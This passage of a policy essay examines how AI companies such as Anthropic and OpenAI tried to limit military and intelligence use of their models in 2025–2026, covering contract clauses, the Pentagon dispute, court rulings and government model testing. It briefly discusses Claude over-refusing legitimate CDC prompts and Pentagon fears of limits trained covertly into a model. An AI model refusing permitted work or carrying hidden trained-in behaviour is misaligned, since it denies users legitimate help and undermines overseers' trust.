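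Public exposure mostly affected when suppliers acted. Lundbeck, Microsoft, Cellebrite and Paragon all did so after journalists, campaigners or another company had revealed the use they objected to. Relying on outsiders in this way is a weak form of monitoring, since it misses any misuse that leaves no trace they can find. A phone may still hold evidence of misuse after it leaves a police station, but people affected by software on a classified military network may never learn that it was involved.

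### Should a company have this power?

Voters can't remove a chief executive, and a supplier may act in secret or in its own commercial interest. Musk wrote in October 2026 that Ukraine's front line would collapse immediately without Starlink. He said this was not a threat, but no government would want to depend on his goodwill. Even the Pentagon has had trouble bargaining with SpaceX, which raised its price for connecting attack drones from $5,000 to $25,000 per terminal during the war with Iran. The Pentagon agreed to pay (Quartz (2026)).

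Smith replied, in his message to Microsoft's staff, that a company may decide what it sells and to whom. This argument is adequate when the customer has other suppliers. Microsoft was not governing Israel when it closed some accounts, and Unit 8200 could take its data elsewhere. The argument is weaker for SpaceX, whose customers in Ukraine had no equivalent service.

Governments can also protect themselves against restrictions and cutoffs by specifying wartime uses in the contract, as Kendall proposed, paying for direct control, or keeping a second supplier. These measures are easier for wealthy governments than for Ukraine, which gets its military service through the US government.

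Defenders of suppliers' restrictions can add that official oversight sometimes fails. If Cellebrite had been required to serve the Serbian police until a Serbian court objected, the police would probably have searched more activists' phones. Requiring companies to carry out every request that a government calls lawful would give officials who misuse a product more power over the people they are supposed to protect.

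The objection is strongest against restrictions imposed without warning during a military operation, such as the reported shutdown near Kherson. It is weaker against limits the customer knew about when it signed the contract, and Anthropic has defended its own restrictions on this ground. But even with advance notice, a private company's power over a government is hardest to justify when the government has no substitute, which is also when a restriction has the most effect.

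## Court and contract records of the dispute over military AI, 2025 to 2026

The Pentagon raised this objection to private power in its dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep two limits on the military's use of its AI model, Claude. The dispute is unusually well documented. Anthropic's lawsuits made public emails and memos that would normally stay secret for decades, and a freedom of information lawsuit by the news site The Intercept produced more than 400 pages of contract documents. But officials blacked out much of the contract text, and no complete agreement for classified use has been made public.

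### From agreement to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks, where the military used Claude through Palantir's Maven system.

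Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The Pentagon worked under these limits for about two years without recording any security concern, and gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

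In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

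Amodei's arguments were largely technical. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought existing law did not account for what AI could do with personal information. Anthropic also argued on moral grounds that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

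While they negotiated, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In a memo of 9 January 2026, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering the safeguards that companies build into their models, as well as the limits in their contracts.

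Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the second that it was essential to national security.

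Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

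Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two laws. Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal. By 1 May, eight companies, not including Anthropic, had agreements for classified networks.

### Two ways to write a limit

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and rejected Anthropic's. The two designs differed mainly in who would decide what the limits meant:

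| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits that refer to existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic wanted a say | The Pentagon, at least at first |
| Technical controls | None once the military had the model | Cloud-only deployment, OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff |

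OpenAI added its surveillance clause on 2 March, after public criticism of its original deal. The clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and two intelligence statutes. It then bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

The clause's opening words could reinforce the ban, or they could limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Suppose the Pentagon buys phone location records from a data broker and asks the model to identify everyone who attended a protest. Most people would call this surveillance, but if government lawyers concluded that the purchase was lawful, the Pentagon could argue that the clause permitted the project. Under Anthropic's wording, the two sides could still argue about whether the project counted as "mass" surveillance, but its legality would not settle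 the question.

Tillipman thinks the narrower reading fits OpenAI's agreement better, because the agreement's other limits also refer to laws and policies that the government interprets. OpenAI and the Pentagon may share a view today of what the Fourth Amendment requires, but they will no longer share it if the government changes its interpretation.

The word "intentionally" creates another gap. An analyst might ask the model to map the contacts of a foreign group and receive profiles of several hundred Americans as a by-product. Because the analyst did not intend to monitor them, the Pentagon could say that nobody had broken the clause. Tillipman warns that the word "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract also covers results that officials could have foreseen. Amodei had described this risk in his emails, and OpenAI's wording does not seem to rule it out.

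The limits on weapons depend even more on the government. On a Lawfare podcast recorded on 2 March, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might be relying in good faith on Pentagon guidelines that the Pentagon was free to change. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. Outsiders cannot check how that works without the full text of the contract.

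OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement. This may be the firmest limit it disclosed, because it is easier to establish which agency has access to a system than what an analyst intended.

### What happens after a breach

A company has few good remedies if the government breaks either kind of limit. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money later. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a more flexible type of deal that the usual law on contract disputes does not cover, so the parties have only the remedies they negotiated. OpenAI has not disclosed what type of agreement it signed.

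The company could try to end the contract, but only after the misuse had happened, and the attempt might fail. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude, and that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

Anthropic would also probably never have learned of a breach. Like Canada after it supplied India's reactor, it had a clear promise about use and little way to check it. OpenAI's design is better in this respect, at least on paper, because the model runs on cloud servers where the company says it can monitor use, update its filters and involve cleared employees. A filter could block a prohibited request before it did any harm, which a court judgment years later could not do.

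But the same contract allows any lawful use, and it is unclear which provision would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful request. Hegseth's January memo suggests that the Pentagon would want the filter removed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped good models would persuade the government to tolerate the company's safeguards "even if our safety stack annoys them". The safeguards therefore depend on OpenAI keeping its technical lead. As far as the records show, neither company had both a clear prohibition and a secure way to enforce it.

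### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

AI companies train their models to decline some requests, so a customer can also loosen a limit by asking for a model that declines less often. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document, version P00003, that called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI appeared to accept that version of the contract in a separate document of 6 February, signed by both sides.

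OpenAI says it rejected the phrase when the Pentagon proposed it in an earlier draft, and that the Pentagon removed it before both sides signed.

The government's account kept changing. The Justice Department lawyer on the case confirmed that the released document was the signed contract. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said days later that the document was not the final version. The Pentagon then said the phrase appeared in no "active" contract with OpenAI. When The Intercept published its report, the Pentagon had not released the version it called correct.

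None of the released papers is marked as a draft, and The Intercept asked only for final documents. Still, a records office could easily have sent the wrong version. The agreement for classified networks, dated 27 February, has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text under it. The documents are therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but weak evidence of what OpenAI accepted.

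A low refusal rate can also be harmless. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which needs to ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The released text does not show which refusals the Pentagon wanted OpenAI to remove. The refused prompts could range from harmless questions about explosives to requests for help with illegal surveillance.

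### The Pentagon's case

Trump's and Hegseth's posts contained insults, but also a serious argument about democratic control. Unlike Amodei, Hegseth answers to an elected president and to Congress. Laws already restrict surveillance and the use of force, and a company that adds its own restrictions partly replaces elected officials' judgment with its own. Anthropic's two limits may seem reasonable, but another supplier could use the same power to forbid support for a particular ally.

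The Pentagon also feared that a tool might fail during an operation. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. A unit under missile attack would be unlikely to have time for such a call.

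An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, in a conversation with a software contractor. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes reports that such an inquiry made officials worry about losing access for some purposes, and that this led them to ask for "all lawful purposes" terms. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question, but officials could still reasonably worry that it might object to a later one.

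Claude's unpredictability gave the Pentagon another argument. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Nobody can inspect a large model and find every behaviour its makers trained into it, so a customer might fear that a supplier who strongly objects to some military uses has built those objections into the product.

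Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) made much the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the August court ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a vital tool.

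Anthropic answered the technical points well. It submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivery. A delivered model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The government then largely abandoned its claim about a shutdown during an operation. According to an Anthropic filing quoted by Law & Crime, Hegseth's "true concern" became that the company might hide limits in a future model before delivery, and that tests could miss them.

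That is possible with any supplier's model. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models of its kind, so the remaining question was whether officials could trust Anthropic. Their distrust was a legitimate reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed their right to do so. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) acknowledged that the department "may choose its contractors" and negotiate its own terms. The lawsuits concerned whether the government could go further and label the company a security threat.

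### The San Francisco rulings

Anthropic challenged most of the government's actions before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who temporarily blocked them on 26 March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. The injunction was narrower than this language might suggest, as Lin (2026) specified that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means.

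Lin gave a final ruling on 27 August, without a trial, because the main facts were not in dispute. To prove unconstitutional retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

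Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and did not really fear sabotage. In the government's own documents, Michael had written that the risk increased when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and no official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael went on negotiating after he had called the company an unacceptable threat, and in April officials discussed working with it on its new model, Mythos.

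The government replied that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without punishment, and that officials acted only after it refused their terms. This is the best argument against the ruling, since the refusal and the publicity happened at almost the same time. Lin answered that the government had to prove it would have taken the same measures because of the refusal alone, and had not done so. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and the private emails about them had stayed polite.

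Lin also ruled for Anthropic on the law behind this part of the designation. Congress passed it in 2010 to address the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic was not such an adversary, that officials had made procedural errors, which they admitted, and that they had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The law also gave Hegseth no authority to make contractors boycott Anthropic in their other business. Gellis and Masnick report in *supply chain risk*, a collection of Techdirt posts, that Lin set the designation aside and made the injunction permanent. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

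### The Washington ruling

Hegseth had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

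On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it. They found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The decision depended heavily on the meaning of a few verbs in the 2018 law, which covers the risk of someone acting to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system in order to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the whole list described hostile acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority disagreed, taking "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither definition requires a bad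 motive, so the majority asked what Anthropic did, "not *why* Anthropic does it".

The majority also rejected the free speech claim. They attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). They deferred to the Pentagon more than Lin had because they thought judges should be slow to second-guess national security assessments.

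Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception, not suppliers in an open contract dispute. She warned that the majority's reading makes a supplier a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares this concern. CCIA has an obvious interest in the question, but Henderson's objection is strong. Software licences routinely restrict what customers may do, and the majority's reading could expose a supplier to exclusion as a security threat over an ordinary restriction.

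On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

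By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks the boycott and most of the wider government ban.

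### What changed in military use

The public record does not show that Anthropic's limits stopped any military use of AI that officials had planned. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. If so, the limits prevented nothing while they were in force. Officials had an interest in denying such plans during a public dispute, and Anthropic could not have checked the denial, but no leaked plan or released document contradicts it.

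The military also kept using Claude after the ban. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used it to help identify targets in Iran. This did not necessarily break Anthropic's terms, which allowed such work if people made the decisions. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military gave assurances that people did make them. When a reporter asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

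The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Anthropic. In early March its chief information officer ordered officials to remove Claude within 180 days, or by early September. In September its chief technology officer said the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Unit 8200 moved much faster, apparently leaving Microsoft within days. But the delay caused the Pentagon few problems, because Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep providing Claude during the transition.

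The outcome is graded "moved to another supplier". OpenAI's limits may yet prevent some uses, but their effect still cannot be determined.

The most likely reason the Pentagon refused the two limits is that it wanted to avoid setting a precedent. Hegseth had just ordered officials to remove suppliers' limits from every AI contract, and an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other companies to ask for their own. He also told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, none of which had raised these concerns. In the simple bargaining illustration, the Pentagon would have accepted the limits, because by its own account they ruled out nothing it wanted to do, and accepting them should have been easier than spending seven months replacing Claude.

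The dispute also does not fit the prediction that technical objections work better than moral ones. Amodei's objections were mostly about Claude's reliability, which his company had the expertise to judge and Pentagon testers could examine for themselves. Hegseth objected to a company having the final say and did not call the concerns mistaken. Better evidence about Claude's error rate would not have answered his objection.

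Suppliers may now have less freedom to set limits. In June a presidential memo required them to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. The General Services Administration has proposed a clause for civilian contracts that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's policies. The dispute probably gave officials another reason to tighten the rules, but it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for all of this, since Hegseth's January memo came before the public confrontation.

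Anthropic's refusal did lead to a court ruling that limits how the government may punish a supplier, and the public reaction pushed OpenAI to add its clause on surveillance. That clause may also have helped the Pentagon by letting it say that a leading AI company with similar concerns had accepted its terms.

Tillipman's main criticism, which applies to both companies' agreements, is that a contract binds only those who sign it. A limit in Anthropic's contract therefore did not restrict what the Pentagon could do with a rival's model. If Congress prohibited a particular kind of surveillance or autonomous weapon, the Pentagon could not avoid the prohibition by changing suppliers.

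## What AI developers can obtain from government partnerships

Congress has passed no such law, so developers who want to limit how governments use AI have to rely on their own dealings with officials. Besides negotiating contracts, they have agreed to place engineers in military units, promised forecasts of AI's dangers, recruited former officials as advisers, and let government scientists test their models. A few technology executives have become army officers. These arrangements give developers information and contacts, but there is no public evidence that they have led a government to drop or narrow a planned use of AI.

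| Form of engagement | What the developer can see | Whom it reaches | Known effect on government use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded engineers | Particular systems in use | Military users and project managers | None |
| Risk forecasts | Briefings on missions, threats and plans | The Pentagon's AI office | None |
| Advisory councils | How former officials expect the government to act | The company's own managers | None |
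| Reserve commissions | Some of the Army's technical problems | Senior Army officers | None |
| Model testing | Some of the government's test results | Testing institutes and intelligence agencies | None, though it has changed companies' products |

### Engineers and risk forecasts

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI covered exchanges of information and expertise as well as software purchases. According to The Intercept, officials could give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, explain what their models could do, and send engineers and policy specialists to simulation exercises. They also promised "risk forecasting", which means predicting the dangers their next models might pose.

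A risk forecast could influence the Pentagon more than an objection to a finished weapon, because it would arrive before officials had committed themselves. But the companies are forecasting the risks of products they want to sell. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls this a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and emphasised risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race. She would prefer to rely on independent assessors.

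Khlaaf is right that the companies should not have the last word, though independent assessors would still depend on them for access to unreleased models. In the meantime, the cheap-talk model suggests that officials reading the companies' forecasts should give little weight to warnings about foreign rivals, which help sell the product, and much more to a company's admission that its model is unfit for a job the Pentagon would pay for. Even such an admission may not persuade officials. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and it still demanded that he drop the limit on that use.

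Embedded engineers get closer to decisions. A contract document of 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. An engineer who sees officers rely on a faulty AI answer may be well placed to object, since the ethics boards that changed decisions had also seen particular projects early.

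The engineer's main job, though, is to make the system useful. Psychologists at interrogations had a similar double role. Secrecy rules would also prevent an engineer from describing a problem to most colleagues at the company. OpenAI's agreement has a "System Oversight" section that might give OpenAI staff some authority, but the government blacked it all out. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

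### Councils and commissions

In August 2025, Anthropic set up a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council whose members included former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and former acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan. People like this can predict how officials will react to a proposal, and they know whom to call. But the council advises Anthropic, not the government, and six months later Hegseth threatened to exclude the company anyway. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), on its board in 2024. Appointees like him may bring the intelligence agencies' outlook into the company as easily as they convey the company's concerns to the agencies.

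In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. They serve part-time in Detachment 201, a unit that advises the Army on adopting commercial technology. The Army wanted help using technology, not limiting it, so it would be unfair to count the lack of new limits as a failure.

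Still, the arrangement works poorly for people who want to criticise a programme. Some of the officers' companies sell to the military, and an officer who thought a project dangerous could not easily campaign against it publicly the way Garwin did against the supersonic airliner.

### Testing before release

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US government's AI institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests companies' models by voluntary arrangement.

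Such tests have improved products. In 2025 the American institute found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them. But this was a company's decision about its own product. No government is known to have cancelled or limited a military system because of the institutes' tests.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second scheme. It creates no mandatory licence, but developers can volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities".

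These tests are unlikely to restrain the security agencies, because they measure something the agencies want. A model that excels at breaking into computers may seem too dangerous to sell to the public but very useful to the NSA. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies in a separate memo to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff.

Outsiders can do little to check how the scheme works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing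 AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

The government has gained considerable influence over the developers. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. The Congressional Research Service says the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime".

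### The cryptography episode

The developers also influenced the government when they found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

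All three companies complied, according to two sources in a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory.

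On 2 December the government publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. VandeHei reports that the companies' findings prompted the NSA to issue this warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

The companies gave their own account three days later in the "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly, and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

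The companies influenced the timing of the warning under unusually good conditions. The NSA has the expertise to check mathematical findings, the government needed to protect its own systems, and officials had no earlier public position to defend. In the dispute over Claude, by contrast, Hegseth had already ordered officials to remove the kind of limit Anthropic wanted.

It is harder to tell whether the companies constrained the state. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so a weakness that nobody else has noticed is valuable to it. A public warning makes such a weakness less useful for spying, because the targets may change their encryption. The companies would have constrained the NSA if their findings had led it to give up a plan to exploit the weaknesses. No such plan is known, so the grade is "cannot be told".

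The pause had a clearer effect on the companies, and not everyone thinks it was wise. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese laboratories kept working, the pause erased most of the American lead in this research.

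### Take part, defer, legislate or leave

People who think developers should work with governments and set limits usually assume that somebody will supply the military anyway. If so, a cautious company that takes the work can refuse the worst uses and tell officials what its models can't do. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement prohibits using its technology for high-stakes automated decisions, in addition to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

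But if the military can always find another supplier, it can switch when it dislikes a company's limits. The cautious company may end up lending its reputation to work it cannot check. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies' close involvement in Pentagon projects casts doubt on their supposed contractual limits.

Others think operational decisions belong to elected governments. Sam Altman said on a 6 December podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct research into code-breaking and "who sees what when", Geo News reported. He called encryption something of a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. Elected officials have a better claim than executives to decide when to use force or keep a secret. That claim is weaker when voters and legislators cannot find out what the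 officials decided, and the public learned of the cryptography pause from anonymous sources. A company can also accept the government's authority over military operations and still decline to build something for them.

Legislation would bind every supplier. It would also reduce secrecy, because Congress has to debate it in public. The 1992 law on nuclear testing limited a reluctant president and gave outside experts specific conditions to cite. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI.

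However, Congress may take years to pass a law, and a developer with a contract to sign this month can't wait that long. The two proposals that the Congressional Research Service describes deal with testing and transparency for AI models. A testing requirement would not by itself stop an agency from using a model for surveillance.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI, thinks safety-minded staff should leave their companies. "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (Bengio, 2026), published in October, is mainly about the danger of losing control of AI, but much of its argument also applies to military contracts. Bengio says safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also admits that he once believed what he needed to believe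 to keep doing work he loved.

This resembles the "effectiveness trap" that Thomson saw in Vietnam-era Washington. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, on colleagues who accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Coxon left the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "playing with our lives", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

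Bengio concedes the main objection to leaving, which is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. If the most worried people leave, their replacements may be less careful. He offers those who leave somewhere to go. The Canadian and German governments have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit AI laboratory he founded. That makes leaving more practical, but it also means he is recruiting.

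In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026), another former insider, explains why he joined METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Outside evaluators usually see less than employees do, but they don't report to a manager at the company.

Staff who stay and object can also lose their access. In October, three former safety researchers said OpenAI had fired them for warning about AI's dangers, and the company denied it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). Whether staff should stay probably depends on the job. Someone who can delay the release of a faulty system has a stronger reason to stay than someone whose managers listen to objections but change nothing.

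### A classified contract, worked through

Suppose an intelligence agency offers a developer a contract to summarise intercepted foreign messages. The developer agrees, on condition that the agency never uses the model to build profiles of the country's own citizens. If the agency is later tempted to do so, whether it keeps its promise depends partly on what it expects to lose by breaking it.

Suppose the profiles are worth 10 to the agency (an invented number). Its expected loss from a breach is the chance that the developer finds out, times the chance that the developer then publishes the breach or withdraws, times the damage this would do to the agency. The promise is credible if this expected loss is more than 10.

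| Situation | Chance of discovery | Chance the developer acts | Damage if it does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts the model, sees the logs and has few rivals | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20 | 12.8 |
| Same, but good substitutes appear | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 5.1 |
| Same as the first, but the developer cannot see the logs | 0.1 | 0.8 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Same as the first, but the agency keeps a working copy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.3 |
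| Same as the first, but the developer is reluctant to publish or leave | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 3.2 |

Only the first situation makes the promise credible. Because the numbers are multiplied together, one low number can make the result low even when the others are high. A developer with an irreplaceable model still has little leverage if it never learns of the breach. Perfect logs don't help much if the agency can switch to a rival. The agency can also reduce the damage by forcing the developer to keep working, so a law that makes this easy weakens the developer's leverage much as a good substitute would.

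Legal backing for the limit has the opposite effect. Suppose a statute prohibits the profiles, an independent inspector discovers half of all breaches, and the agency loses 30 through court orders and funding cuts for each breach discovered. The agency's expected loss per breach then rises by 15, enough to deter it even if the developer sees nothing.

Real officials do not calculate this neatly, and they may convince themselves that they are not breaking the promise. So the wording of the limit also matters, as it did in OpenAI's surveillance clause.

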